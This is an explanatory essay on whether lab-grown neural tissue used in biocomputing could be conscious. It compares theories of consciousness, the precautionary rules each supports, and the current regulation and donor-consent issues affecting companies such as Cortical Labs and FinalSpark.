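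Wood and colleagues are right that a list of present defects is a weak basis for long-term predictions, since engineers are working on most of the defects. But sceptics treat consciousness like other abilities that organoids lack, such as seeing, moving, remembering faces and waking up, which nobody expects them to acquire just by growing older. The comparison with the heart also supports the sceptics more than Wood and colleagues notice. A heart organoid beats because even small patches of heart muscle beat, but it doesn't pump blood around a body, because that takes chambers, valves and vessels in the right arrangement. Wood and colleagues would need a reason to think that consciousness is more like beating than like pumping.

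Kosik and his critics, Wood and colleagues, disagree less than their tone suggests. Wood and colleagues say Kosik claims there is "no possibility" of consciousness in organoids soon. He doesn't use that phrase, but he does rule out consciousness with current and near-future technology. He leaves open whether a more perfect organoid could be conscious, and Wood and colleagues accept that an organoid with all the right networks might still be an "empty house". They mostly disagree about how soon the question will become urgent and who bears the burden of proof.

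### Owen's missing subject

The philosopher Matthew Owen, who led the earlier work applying three theories to organoids, has since become more doubtful that they could be conscious. In Undark's *Why Lab-Grown Brain Cells Might Never Become Conscious*, he contrasts two views. On one, consciousness is a certain kind of neural activity, so an organoid with that activity is conscious. On the other, consciousness is a capacity of a subject, such as a person or an animal, who uses a brain to exercise it. If organoids aren't subjects, they can't be conscious on this view, whatever their neurons do. He thinks the Pong cultures learned in the way a website's algorithm learns that he likes skiing videos.

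Owen says we should be far more worried about organoids than about AI, because organoids have much more in common with our brains. He says we should be far less worried about them than about human fetuses, which come from a process known to produce conscious subjects. The comparison with AI fits most naturally with the view that neural activity matters in itself. On the other view, resembling a brain isn't enough, so organoids could be as ineligible for consciousness as computers. His ranking makes sense for someone who is unsure which view is right. But he doesn't provide a test for whether a piece of tissue is a subject, so a laboratory can't use his view to decide which tissue to worry about.

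### The calibration problem

*A repeated awakening study exploring the capacity of complexity measures* explains that there is no established way to measure consciousness objectively. Doctors depend on what people say and how they respond. Researchers therefore have to validate every measure of consciousness on beings that we already believe to be conscious at some times and not at others.

A measure that works on other people has a fair chance of working on unresponsive patients, because they have human brains that used to be conscious. Researchers have also used PCI in rodents, which can't report dreams but do sleep, wake and go under anaesthesia, so scores can be compared across those states. A culture has no behaviour that distinguishes waking from sleeping, so researchers can't check whether a higher score corresponds to any other sign of consciousness.

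Theorists of consciousness also disagree about what PCI tracks. Barrett and colleagues count its success in people as evidence consistent with integrated information theory, which inspired the measure. But global workspace theory also predicts widespread, varied responses in conscious brains, so the same results can't distinguish between the two theories. Supporters of different theories would therefore draw different conclusions from a high score in a culture.

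| View | What a high PCI would indicate about a culture |
|---|---|
| **Integrated information theory** | Its neurons probably affect one another in varied and integrated ways, though PCI isn't Φ |
| **Global workspace theory** | Signals spread widely, but there may be no separate modules to use them |
| **Seth's biological naturalism** | Its activity is complex, but it still has no body to regulate |
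| **Owen's subject view** | Nothing about consciousness unless the culture is a subject |

A low score wouldn't be conclusive either. One of the Moscow patients scored below the threshold despite showing signs of awareness, and a few dozen electrodes could easily miss complex activity in thick tissue.

Scores are more useful for comparing tissues tested in the same way. If chemicals that promote wakefulness doubled an assembloid's PCI but barely changed a flat culture's, the assembloid would share one more feature with a brain that can wake up. But such chemicals already raise PCI by 80% in slices of cortex in a dish, and hardly anyone thinks the slices wake up.

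## The avoidance rules that each view supports

No measurement can yet show whether a piece of tissue has experiences, so anyone who wants to avoid creating a sentient system by accident must decide in advance what not to build. The sensible limits depend on what consciousness requires. Few theorists state the limits that follow from their own view, so most avoidance rules for biocomputing are inferences from theories developed for other reasons.

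### Biological naturalism: keep the work on digital chips

If only living things can be conscious, a program on an ordinary digital chip can't suffer, however clever it is. A biological naturalist who wants to avoid causing suffering should therefore use digital hardware wherever it is adequate, and save living neural tissue for work that needs it. Seth argues that nobody should set out to create conscious machines for their own sake, and that people should keep updating their estimates of which technologies might be conscious and steer development away from those. He is writing about AI and doesn't state the rule about hardware, but his advice also supports choosing chips over neurons.

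The rule permits language models and simulations of any size. It forbids replacing chips with neurons merely to save electricity. It would also restrict silicon machines that became sufficiently lifelike, such as ones that repaired and rebuilt their own parts.

Taken literally, a limit on living material would cover liver organoids and baker's yeast. The rule therefore needs a further condition, and biological naturalists disagree about which one. Someone who accepts Seth's account could prohibit neurons from regulating a body, so engineers could use neurons but could not make their food or oxygen depend on how well they perform. Someone who shares Godfrey-Smith's interest in brain rhythms would limit the use of tissue that is large and organised enough to produce them.

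Under this rule, computing would give up whatever advantage living neurons turn out to have, which is hard to estimate without published benchmarks. Medicine could lose more. If restrictions on human neural tissue led researchers to return to mice, they would be replacing tissue whose consciousness is doubtful with an animal that almost everyone thinks is conscious. A biological naturalist should therefore prefer chips to organoids and organoids to mice.

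### Integrated information theory: limit physical feedback

A supporter of integrated information theory should avoid building large networks of physical parts that densely affect one another, whatever the parts are made of. This rule is also an inference. It permits running any program on a conventional computer, even a simulation of a whole human brain, because the computer's circuits break up into tiny complexes. It forbids large, densely connected cultures and neuromorphic chips with similar wiring. The rule has to cover building the network as well as using it, because silent neurons still count under the theory, so the owner of a CL1 couldn't comply by leaving it idle.

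Dividing the tissue would help. An engineer who needs 200,000 neurons could put them in ten separate wells of 20,000, with software passing a few signals between the wells. If those links are narrow enough, no complex should contain more than 20,000 neurons. The division would matter much less to a functionalist, since the wells could still exchange information, and not at all to a biopsychist, since the number of living cells is the same.

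The rule would seriously restrict biocomputing because feedback connections give a network its short memory, which is one of the main reasons to use living tissue as a reservoir. It would also be very hard to enforce. Nobody can calculate Φ for a culture, so a regulator would have to rely on rough substitutes, such as the number of neurons in one piece of tissue. Since the theory's supporters have no account of valence, as Birch points out, the rule limits consciousness in general and can't single out the systems that might suffer.

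### Functionalism: limit the architecture

A functionalist should be wary of combining the features that scientific theories associate with consciousness, such as a global workspace, self-monitoring and a model of attention. This rule permits flat cultures of almost any size as long as they stay disorganised, but it restricts assembloids whose specialised regions share information through a central hub, or software organised the same way.

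*Artificial Suffering* (Metzinger, 2021) comes closest to stating an explicit rule of this kind. Metzinger, a philosopher, lists four conditions that he thinks any system must meet to suffer, and argues that blocking any one of them would prevent suffering. One condition is consciousness. Another is a conscious model of oneself, because he thinks a being suffers only if it experiences the bad state as its own. He deliberately leaves open what the system is made of, so the same precaution would work in neurons or silicon. An engineer who followed him could build a capable system without a self-model, but that would reassure only people who agree that suffering requires one. Someone who thinks a fish can be in pain without any sense that the pain is its own would want a stricter rule.

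Architectural limits could be burdensome because the features they restrict are probably useful. Seth gives as examples coping with new situations, learning from small amounts of data and judging one's own reliability, all of which seem closely tied to consciousness in people. He thinks engineers could provide these abilities in ways different enough from biology to keep the risk low, but acknowledges that what counts as different enough depends on one's theory. A functionalist can't count a change of material as a difference. Most of the burden would therefore fall on software companies, which build far more systems with sophisticated architectures than biocomputing companies do.

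### Cellular theories: no line without degrees

If every living cell feels something, a rule cannot use the presence of feeling to permit some living systems and forbid others. A ban on creating or killing anything that feels would rule out baking bread, handwashing and most of medicine. The only workable rule is one of degree, such as using fewer cells and treating them more gently. Applying it to biocomputing would require some idea of how much a neuron feels compared with other cells, which nobody has.

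Birch excludes single cells from practical decisions. By his definition, a system is a sentience candidate only if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience and is rich enough for people to identify what might harm the system and design precautions. There is no such evidence about yeast, so even someone who believed that yeast could feel wouldn't know how to treat it better.

### Three cases

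These rules give different results for a flat CL1 culture, a large assembloid and a digital simulation. Suppose the assembloid has several specialised regions, remembers what it learns from day to day, and controls a robot that sends signals back to it, though nobody has built one like this. Suppose also that the simulation faithfully reproduces how the neurons in one of the other two systems affect one another.

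| View behind the rule | Flat CL1 culture | Large assembloid in a closed loop | Digital simulation of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Biological naturalism** | Allow if chips won't do | Restrict, especially if it regulates its own survival | Allow |
| **Integrated information theory** | Limit the size and density of the network | Restrict, unless the regions are only weakly linked | Allow on a conventional computer |
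| **Functionalism** | Allow | Restrict if it develops a workspace or monitors itself | Same as for the tissue |
| **Cellular theories** | Treat like the same number of other cells | Treat like the same number of other cells | Allow, since it has no cells |

No view gives a strong reason to ban the CL1. Biological naturalists object that chips are a safer way to do the same work, which is a reason to avoid the device even for someone who doesn't think it is probably conscious. The large assembloid is a better target for restrictions because biological naturalists, functionalists and supporters of integrated information theory all have reasons to worry about it.

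The views disagree most about the simulation. A functionalist can allow a simulation of the flat culture but must restrict a simulation of the assembloid if the assembloid itself needs restricting. Replacing the robot with a virtual one wouldn't remove the need for restriction because, as Seth notes, virtual bodies and environments should be good enough if computation is enough for consciousness. For a supporter of integrated information theory, whether to restrict the simulation depends on the hardware. Running it on a neuromorphic chip wired like the original tissue could turn a harmless program into a system as worrying as the assembloid.

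### How much evidence should trigger precautions

Several writers have tried to set a threshold for precaution that doesn't depend on choosing one theory. *Human Brain Organoids and Consciousness* (Niikawa, Hayashi and colleagues, 2022) makes the most cautious proposal. It argues that we should presume something is conscious if theorists disagree about whether it is and treating it as unconscious would do it more harm than good. It considers both conditions already met for current organoids because some theories allow that they are conscious.

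Anything that might be conscious meets the harm condition. If an organoid is conscious, ignoring this might hurt it, and if it isn't, nothing can hurt it. Niikawa and colleagues consider harms to other beings, such as patients who miss out on a treatment, at a later stage, when they ask whether the precaution has drawbacks serious enough to cancel it. ASHBi (2022), the Kyoto University institute where one of them works, said the framework could also apply to fetuses, animals and robots. A digital simulation of a culture would qualify too, as long as functionalists and biological naturalists still disagree.

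Once we presume that so many things are conscious, we can no longer use the presumption to decide which ones need protection. Niikawa and colleagues deal with this by asking what kinds of experience an organoid could have, and in particular whether any could feel good or bad. They consider this an easier question than whether the organoid is conscious at all. It is also more useful, since a system that cannot have bad experiences needs less protection. But we would need much the same disputed theories to find out which experiences a piece of tissue could have.

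Metzinger wants a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. He doesn't set a minimum probability for that risk. He argues that we understand consciousness and suffering too poorly to calculate it, that suffering machines could one day outnumber people, and that it is wrong to take so large a risk without knowing how likely it is. He also wants research on artificial suffering during the ban, and the results could lead to the ban being repealed early or extended.

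The moratorium's wording is poorly suited to biocomputing. It covers "post-biotic" systems, and Metzinger defines synthetic phenomenology as the attempt to create conscious states on artificial hardware. The moratorium therefore seems to exclude the human neurons in a CL1, but could cover a simulation of them. A biological naturalist would think this was backwards. The reasoning behind the moratorium doesn't support exempting the neurons either, since nobody can calculate the risk for a large assembloid any better than for a machine.

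Critics of the proposal can also reject the moratorium for AI. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) does so, arguing that the case for it rests on a category error and describing the danger as an explosion of human-like suffering. But Metzinger's case doesn't depend on the suffering being human-like, since he allows that machines might suffer in ways we can't imagine.

### Birch's brainstem rule

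Birch looks for agreement about which theories deserve to be taken seriously. These range from restrictive views, on which sentience requires parts of the prefrontal cortex that only primates have, to inclusive views, on which a midbrain or an insect brain structure with a similar function is enough. He excludes the view that sentience requires language because people who temporarily lose their language after a brain injury can often describe what they experienced once it returns. He also excludes the full version of integrated information theory, which he considers too speculative to guide policy.

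A system is a sentience candidate if at least one reasonable theory, together with the evidence, makes its sentience a realistic possibility. Decision-makers then have to consider what precautions would be proportionate, but they don't have to conclude that the system is sentient.

Birch proposes treating an organoid as a sentience candidate if it has a working brainstem, including the midbrain, that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles. He applies this to organoids of any size, because he doesn't find small size reassuring. Bees are sentience candidates with about a million neurons, some organoids already have about that many, and researchers hope to grow organoids with ten million.

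He bases the rule on brain death. Every theory in his range implies that a person whose brainstem has irreversibly stopped working is no longer sentient. On midbrain theories, the mechanisms of feeling are gone. On theories that place consciousness in the cortex, the cortex can't sustain consciousness without the brainstem, even though the brainstem doesn't produce it. Present organoids have no brainstem, so neither kind of theory gives much reason to think they are sentient.

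An organoid could acquire a brainstem by growing one or by connecting to an animal's. In an experiment Birch cites, organoids grew connections into a mouse's spinal cord and made nearby muscle contract. He imagines a future version that uses a mouse's whole living brainstem. He also explicitly includes artificial substitutes. These matter for biocomputing because engineers already stimulate their tissue electrically and might try to keep it in a more wakeful state.

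It is less clear what would count as a substitute. Suppose a CL1's software stimulated the culture for sixteen hours a day and let it rest for eight. The tissue would have a daily cycle, but on the theories that place feeling in the midbrain, a timer doesn't do what a midbrain does. On the cortical theories, artificial arousal might be enough if the cortex were mature and organised. A flat culture with a timer therefore shouldn't count as a sentience candidate, but a large cortical assembloid with artificial arousal might. Applying the rule sensibly means examining the tissue as well as its stimulation.

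The brainstem rule is meant to identify clear candidates for sentience, and Birch accepts that there may be other routes to it. For organoids that meet the rule, he discusses either banning the creation of that type, perhaps temporarily, or requiring ethical review like that for animal experiments. Under the review option, researchers would have to show that a simpler organoid wouldn't do. He opposes a ban on all organoid research because much of it could replace experiments on animals.

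### Stricter tests and the case for taking the risk

Croxford and Bayne want stronger grounds for precaution than an inability to rule consciousness out. Otherwise, they argue, we would also have to protect plants and large language models, since some accounts allow that these might be conscious. They require "reasonable suspicion", meaning that consciousness in the system is a live possibility on assumptions that most experts share. They think newborns, some patients with severe brain damage and many animals meet this test. No single theory can establish reasonable suspicion in their sense, because no theory has wide enough support.

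This makes a practical difference for an organoid with a midbrain but no other reason for concern. Birch would call it a sentience candidate because midbrain theories are reasonable. Croxford and Bayne could reply that most experts don't accept those theories. Their test avoids letting a minority theory set policy, but experts in a new field may not share any assumptions, and the test would then never be met, however serious the disagreement.

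*Neural Organoids*, a 2026 paper in the *Cambridge Quarterly of Healthcare Ethics*, sets the threshold at a "non-trivial empirical likelihood" that a type of organoid can have valenced experience, so consciousness alone isn't enough. It objects to arguments that switch between meanings of "possible", since something can be possible but very unlikely. It concludes that organoids haven't reached the threshold and probably won't in the near or medium term. However, it doesn't give a number for "non-trivial", so people who agree that the chance is about 1% could still disagree about whether that is trivial.

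| Proposal | Flat CL1 culture | Large assembloid in a closed loop | Digital simulation of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Niikawa and colleagues** | Presume conscious, if their argument extends to flat tissue | Presume conscious | Presume conscious while theorists disagree |
| **Metzinger** | Outside the wording of the ban | Outside the wording of the ban | Ban if it knowingly risks consciousness |
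| **Birch** | Not a candidate | A candidate if it has a working brainstem or a substitute | Not covered by the brainstem rule |
| **Croxford and Bayne** | Probably below the threshold | Unsettled; they set such systems aside | Probably below the threshold |
| ***Neural Organoids*** | Below the threshold | Below it for now | Not discussed |

The table's verdicts for the CL1 and the simulation are mostly inferences, because these authors wrote about organoids or AI, not every kind of biocomputer.

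Some people would continue the research even if it might create suffering. McKeown (2023), in *Cerebral Organoid Research Ethics and Pinning the Tail on the Donkey*, expects researchers to create conscious assembloids eventually because the best models of brain disease will be the ones most like brains. He accepts the risk of suffering for the sake of treatments for people, and acknowledges that his position puts human welfare first. His argument gives much less support to biocomputing, because it is harder to justify a risk of suffering for a cheaper way to steer a robot than for a possible treatment for a severe brain disease.

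Precaution also takes up attention that ethicists could give to more immediate problems. Harris and colleagues discuss, for example, what happens when researchers rely on AI analyses of organoid data for drug discovery or clinical decisions.

### Singled out does not mean most at risk

Leaning towards biological naturalism isn't enough to make a neural culture a greater worry than a language model. Suppose a person's credence in biological naturalism (how likely they think it is to be true) is b, and their credence in functionalism is 1 − b. All the probabilities here are invented for illustration.

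| If this view is true | Chance that the culture is conscious | Chance that the language model is conscious |
|---|---|---|
| **Biological naturalism** | 0.01 | 0 |
| **Functionalism** | 0.0001 | 0.02 |

The overall chances are:

Culture: 0.01b + 0.0001(1 − b)

Language model: 0.02(1 − b)

The culture is more likely than the language model to be conscious only if 0.01b is greater than 0.0199(1 − b), or b is above about 0.67. Someone who is 60% confident in biological naturalism, which rules out consciousness in the language model completely, should still give the model a 0.8% chance of being conscious and the culture only 0.6%.

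The result depends heavily on the first number in the table. If a flat culture has only a 0.001 chance of being conscious on biological naturalism, b has to exceed 0.95 for the culture to be more likely to be conscious than the language model. Someone might give a large assembloid a 0.05 chance on biological naturalism and a 0.01 chance on functionalism, in which case b would only have to exceed about 0.17. Someone who accepted these estimates could reasonably restrict large assembloids but not today's flat cultures.

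The number of systems matters too. Melbourne and Singapore have 140 CL1s between them. If each culture has a 0.6% chance of being conscious, the expected number of conscious cultures is about 0.8. But the cultures are similar enough that most likely none is conscious, with a small chance that nearly all of them are.

Counting language models is harder, and how they are counted can change which concern is larger, even if the chance that a given system is conscious stays the same. If each of a million simultaneous conversations counts as a separate possible subject with a 0.8% chance of being conscious, the expected number of conscious subjects is 8,000. The cultures would then be the larger concern in total only if their experiences were more than 9,000 times as intense, or mattered that much more for some other reason. If all the conversations belong to a single subject, the expected number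 is 0.008, and the cultures are the larger concern by a factor of about a hundred.

These figures do not yet give the risk of suffering, which also depends on the chance that a conscious system has bad experiences. A culture might be more likely than a language model to be conscious but less likely to be sentient, or the reverse.

Even the smaller risk may be worth avoiding if doing so causes little disruption. Around 20 customers pay to use Cortical Labs' neurons, while enormous numbers of people use language models, so limiting biocomputers would currently be far less disruptive than restricting language models. A greater danger from another technology doesn't justify dismissing an easy precaution for cultures.

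### Where the rules conflict

Moving work from tissue to silicon is the obvious precaution for a biological naturalist, but it may not satisfy a functionalist. Suppose a company replaces a large assembloid with a faithful digital simulation. A biological naturalist would consider the problem solved. A functionalist would think that the simulation was as likely to suffer as the assembloid, and that the company could now easily make a thousand copies of it. For a supporter of integrated information theory, the risk would depend on the hardware running the simulation.

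In most cases, though, nobody needs to simulate the tissue. A short, conventional program can play Pong well, and another can tell handwritten zeros from ones. Neither needs a global workspace, a model of itself or a living cell. Replacing a culture with the simplest program that does the job therefore reduces the risk under biological naturalism without adding a significant risk under functionalism. The conflict returns if the replacement is a large AI system with the architecture that functionalists worry about. It also returns if the purpose is to study human neurons, since a Pong program can't show how a drug affects them.

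Strict limits on organoids could also lead to more experiments on mice, whose suffering is hardly in doubt. Birch argues that reviewers should compare the possible harm to an organoid with the known harm to the animals it would replace. In medical research, this comparison should usually favour using the organoid. It rarely arises in commercial biocomputing, where the alternative to a culture is ordinary hardware.

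It may also be impossible to learn where consciousness begins without creating it. McKeown considers a programme that would deliberately produce conscious organoids so that later researchers could stay below the threshold. He rejects it, partly because he thinks treating some diseases will require tissue above the threshold anyway. Metzinger wants much more research on suffering but warns that this research might produce the first artificial suffering. A strict rule against building conscious systems therefore makes it harder to learn which systems the rule should cover.

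### Rules that the different views can share

People who disagree about consciousness can still support some of the same limits. The easiest to support is a rule against trying to build conscious systems for their own sake. Seth states this rule for AI, and Metzinger's moratorium includes a stronger version. Both apply it to machines, but their reason, the danger of creating new forms of suffering, applies equally to tissue. Almost nobody would lose anything valuable by following this rule, because a biocomputer's customers are paying for computation.

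A ban on deliberately building pain pathways into biocomputers is nearly as easy to defend. Birch doesn't propose this ban, but his warning about pain circuits in organoids supports it. The ban would rule out adding pain-sensing cells to make a culture learn faster, or training the tissue by cutting off its oxygen when it makes mistakes. A functionalist would want to extend it to software that copied the same circuits. Metzinger expects artificial suffering to become commercially attractive if it helps systems learn, so developers may be tempted to build such pathways.

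Medical research would need an exception, because laboratories build assembloids that carry pain signals to study chronic pain, and McKeown notes that modelling some brain disorders may require putting the tissue under stress. Ethical review of the kind Birch recommends could decide whether a study needs such tissue. A company would find it hard to justify using such tissue only to improve performance at a game.

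Most of the views also support scaling in stages. Engineers would change one important feature at a time, such as the number of neurons, the number of regions, how long the tissue retains information, or whether it affects its own survival. They would compare the new system with the previous one before going further. Sleep-wake cycles would be a reason to stop under the brainstem rule. A functionalist would look for one region broadcasting to the others or tracking their reliability, while a supporter of integrated information theory would watch for signals that spread further and in more varied ways.

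Staged scaling would slow development, and it wouldn't satisfy Niikawa and colleagues, who would begin precautions at the first stage. But it would let engineers undo the step that produced a warning sign. If they added a midbrain, long-term memory and a robot body all at once and the tissue began to wake and sleep, they wouldn't know which of the three to remove.

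## The rules now in force and what biocomputing companies do

*Neural Organoids*, a May 2026 report by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body, found that no British law or regulator covers the making or use of neural organoids. (The report shares its title with the ethics paper discussed earlier.) No British statute would stop a company from adding pain-sensing cells to a biocomputer, or from making the tissue's oxygen supply depend on how well it played a game. The existing rules mostly concern how scientists obtain human cells, what they do to animals, and what funders and journals expect of them.

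### Why the law stops at the cell line

Britain's Human Tissue Act 2004 protects people who give blood or skin for research, but it excludes material created outside the body. The regulator therefore oversees the donated sample but not the stem cells that laboratories make from it, or the neurons grown from those stem cells. Embryo law has a similar limit, since the fertility regulator's remit ends once scientists have taken an embryo apart to make a stem cell line. The Health Research Authority (2026) told the council that organoid research falls within its remit "if it involves people or their tissue", but it isn't obvious whether neurons grown from an old, anonymous cell line still count as somebody's tissue.

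Rules for human research protect the donor rather than the tissue. British animal law doesn't cover a human assembloid either, because it protects only living vertebrates and cephalopods, such as octopuses. A scientist who transplants an organoid into a mouse needs a licence only because the law protects the mouse.

Other countries have similar gaps. According to the Nuffield report, organoids made from reprogrammed adult cells are largely unregulated at the federal level in the United States, and privately funded laboratories have more freedom than federally funded ones. Germany strictly controls embryonic stem cells, allowing only imported lines created before May 2007, but those controls don't cover reprogrammed adult cells. Its national academy, the Leopoldina, judged in 2023 that existing rules were adequate for organoids in a dish. It recommended continued monitoring, and specialised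 review for transplants into animal brains.

The countries that host the biocomputing companies also have laws that centre on the donor or the patient. Switzerland's Human Research Act covers research on disease and on how the human body works, and exempts anonymised biological material. FinalSpark's customers could well fall outside it if they use anonymised cells for computing. Singapore's Human Biomedical Research Act of 2015 governs biomedical research and tissue banks. Australia relies heavily on its National Statement on Ethical Conduct in Human Research, which is guidance, though public funders require grant recipients to comply with it. The European Union's directive on laboratory animals, like the British law, protects live vertebrates and cephalopods. All of these rules took shape before companies began renting out human neurons, so it is uncertain how they apply to that business.

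Patent law shows that legislators have worried most about where cells come from. The European Union's highest court ruled in 2011 that inventions based on human embryos can't be patented, whereas British guidance allows patents on inventions using reprogrammed adult cells if they meet the usual conditions. This distinction matters a great deal to people who object to destroying embryos, but under every theory of consciousness discussed so far, the same network of neurons would have the same chance of being conscious whether it came from an embryo or a blood sample.

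### Guidance and funding conditions

The most influential guidance comes from the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), a professional body. Its guidelines sort research into work that scientists only have to report, work that needs specialised review, and work that nobody should do. According to the 2025 edition, as quoted by the Nuffield Council, there is no evidence of "issues of concern" such as consciousness or pain perception in organoids. The guidelines also advise researchers to be aware of ethical issues that may arise as organoids mature for longer or as scientists join several together.

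That is a fair description of present tissue, but the guidelines don't specify what would change that conclusion. They require only reporting for organoids kept in a dish, however complex the tissue becomes, according to the 2025 Asilomar Conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026). The society has substantially revised its guidelines three times in 18 years. According to BioNews' *ISSCR requires expanded oversight of embryo models, bans ectogenesis*, the latest update deals with embryo-like structures grown from stem cells and bans trying to develop them outside the body.

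The guidelines aren't law, but some funders require compliance and journals check for it. A university laboratory that needs grants and publications therefore has strong reasons to follow them, while a company funded by investment and subscriptions has fewer. Cortical Labs does publish papers, so journal editors can ask about the experiments in them, but not about everything customers run on rented neurons.

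The US National Academies, which advise the American government, examined the subject in *The Emerging Field of Human Neural Organoids, Transplants, and Chimeras*, published in April 2021, before the Pong paper and the CL1. According to Heidt in *New Report Dissects Ethics of Emerging Human Brain Cell Models*, the academies considered existing oversight sufficient. They write such reports only when somebody pays for them, and participants at Asilomar worried that there might never be another on organoids.

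Funding conditions are firmer than guidance, but they apply only to funding recipients. The US National Science Foundation's organoid-intelligence programme requires projects to address the ethical and social questions they raise as well as the engineering. In August 2024 the foundation announced US$14 million for "bioengineered systems and ethical biocomputing research". A privately funded company can do the same experiments without meeting this requirement.

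China has gone furthest in writing guidance specifically for organoids. In April 2025 a national ethics committee issued guidelines that call for specialised review committees, fresh consent when research takes an unexpected direction, and the use of several methods, including recordings of electrical activity, to monitor neural organoids for signs of consciousness. The guidelines don't yet set numerical thresholds, which would be difficult to choose without a validated measure of consciousness in tissue.

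| Rule | Status | What it requires for neurons on a chip |
|---|---|---|
| **UK Human Tissue Act** | Law | Consent for the donated sample; nothing for the neurons grown from it |
| **UK animal research law** | Law | Nothing unless the tissue goes into an animal |
| **US National Science Foundation programme** | Funding condition | Attention to ethics in the projects it funds |
| **ISSCR guidelines** | Voluntary, though some funders and journals enforce them | Reporting, but no special review |
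| **National Academies report** | Advice | Nothing binding |
| **Chinese organoid guidelines** | Official ethics guidance | Specialist review and monitoring, if the tissue counts as an organoid |

The last row matters especially for Cortical Labs, because guidance about organoids may not apply to its flat cultures. The Nuffield Council extends its recommendations to "similar models", but its examples are assembloids and organoids that mix cells from several donors. Leaving out flat cultures would be reasonable on most theories of consciousness, but a company could then move to more organised tissue without already being part of a system that would detect the change.

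### Asilomar and the call for a permanent international process

In November 2025, Sergiu Pașca, whose laboratory built the assembloid that carries pain signals, and 16 co-authors published *The need for a global effort to attend to human neural organoid and assembloid research* in *Science* (Pașca, Arlotta, Campbell and colleagues, 2025). They called for a continuing international process to collect information about the field, encourage public discussion and offer guidance when needed. They left open whether an existing organisation or a new one should run it. The process they proposed would be advisory, with no power to forbid experiments.

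Four days later, many of them met other scientists, ethicists, lawyers, patient advocates and journalists at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had debated the safety of genetic engineering in 1975. Participants at the 2025 conference gave the lack of connections between the thalamus and the cortex as one reason to think present organoids are unlikely to be conscious, but they also made Birch's point that some organoids have as many neurons as a bee.

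They suggested comparing organoids with simple animals, tracking features such as sustained rhythms, and deciding which combinations of size, complexity and function should trigger compulsory ethical review. They didn't choose any combinations, so the meeting's suggestions were less definite than the thresholds philosophers have proposed. A threshold would also be hard to apply at present because, as one working group pointed out, "We don't know how much neural organoid research is being done."

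The working groups generally preferred "light touch" guidance to binding regulation. They suggested that journals, funders and professional societies could encourage compliance, but these institutions have the least influence over a company that sells computing time. Nobody from Cortical Labs or FinalSpark is on the published list of attendees, although biocomputing was on the agenda. The conference report recommends bringing in more industry perspectives.

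As a next step, the report proposes a two- to three-year process to draft guidelines on animal welfare, donor consent, misuse, communication and medical applications. The list does not include sentience. The report leaves the question of thresholds to a parallel academic discussion and advises against making the guidelines wait for it. This would get practical advice to laboratories sooner, but the first international guidelines could appear without any limit designed to prevent suffering in tissue.

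The British effort focuses more on sentience. In its report, the Nuffield Council recommends that regulators, funders, tissue banks and scientific societies write guidance that defines sentience for organoids and identifies features that may indicate it. Under the council's plan, finding one of these features would lead to closer ethical scrutiny but would not automatically halt the research. In July 2026 the British Neuroscience Association announced in *BNA helps shape national best practice for neural organoid research* (2026) that interested organisations had met and agreed to form an alliance to write the guidance, with the Nuffield Council as coordinator.

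The council opposes new legislation for now, calling it premature and disproportionate, but wants the government to prepare options in case the science changes. It also wants universities and companies in Britain to log every project that develops or uses neural organoids, and proposes work towards a central record. Its guidance is meant to help private firms too, since they may have no established ethics review. If British institutions adopted the logging rule, it should also cover a researcher in Britain who rented FinalSpark's organoids remotely, though it would not bind FinalSpark itself.

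### What Cortical Labs and FinalSpark do

*Biocomputing*, a news article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* (Spichak, 2026), reports that both companies are working with bioethicists to ensure responsible use. The article doesn't identify the bioethicists or explain whether they can stop an experiment, so their role could be anything from an occasional conversation to a veto.

Some of Cortical Labs' engagement with ethicists is easier to check because it is public. Brett Kagan, a senior figure at the company, is a co-author of *Ethics and Regulation of Human Brain Organoid Research* (Ishida, Kagan and colleagues, 2026), which gives the recommendations of the Asia Pacific Neuroethics Working Group. He is therefore helping to write recommendations for his own field, which is a reason to want outside review as well.

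Kagan has also changed how he describes the work. After the dispute over the title of the Pong paper, he told *Nature*, "I wouldn't use the word sentient going forward" (quoted in Harris, McGivern and colleagues, 2026, *Integrating neural organoids and AI*). The change should reduce confusion, though it doesn't affect what anyone does to the cells.

A company's control over its users depends on what it sells. According to Spichak, Cortical Labs sells CL1s, rents out cells through the cloud, and will run a whole experiment for a customer. When it runs the experiment itself, it knows exactly what is being done. When customers use the cloud, every pulse passes through its equipment, so it could set limits and keep records. It has much less control over a CL1 in somebody else's laboratory.

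FinalSpark charges about US$1,000 a month for access to its platform and gives selected research groups free access. The Nuffield report, citing an article in *Nature*, states that users don't have to disclose how they will use the organoids. A university researcher may still need approval from an ethics committee, but a private customer might not. Spichak reports that FinalSpark has also connected its platform to a large language model that can run experiments for researchers. This allows many more experiments to run without a person considering each one, so the lack of a disclosure requirement matters more.

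Both companies reportedly work with bioethicists, but that is not an independent check of their practices. An inspector would need to compare each company's public commitments with the terms its customers accept, its donors' consent forms, its stimulation records and any projects it has refused. This audit would be fairly modest because much of the evidence is already digital.

Thomas Hartung of Johns Hopkins University, one of the founders of organoid intelligence, says an ethicist sits in on all his laboratory's meetings so they can raise concerns before an experiment begins. This is only his own account, but it at least specifies when the ethicist takes part. A company could adopt the same practice without waiting for a new law.

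### Consent to become part of a computer

People who give blood or skin for stem cell research often agree to a broad range of future uses. This suits researchers because stem cell lines last indefinitely and nobody can predict every use. But some donors may have agreed to "research" years before anyone considered renting out neurons grown from their cells.

The 2025 Asilomar Conference considered biocomputing a use of donated cells that might trouble people who are otherwise happy to help research. Some may have religious or moral objections to joining human tissue to a machine, and others may consider it disrespectful. The tissue can't keep a donor's memories, because the stem cells come from blood or skin and the neurons form new connections in the dish, but a few donors may still worry that it does and may want the chance to refuse. An American study described in the Nuffield report found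 that some people felt a metaphysical connection would remain between a donor and an organoid grown from the donor's cells.

Participants at Asilomar didn't agree on how specific consent should be. A form listing every possible experiment would be unreadable and soon out of date. But a form could ask one question, separate from those about medical research, about whether a company may use the donor's cells for commercial computing. The Nuffield Council recommends mentioning neural organoids on consent forms when that use is realistically foreseeable. Donors to a biocomputing company would also need to know that their cells would be used for computing.

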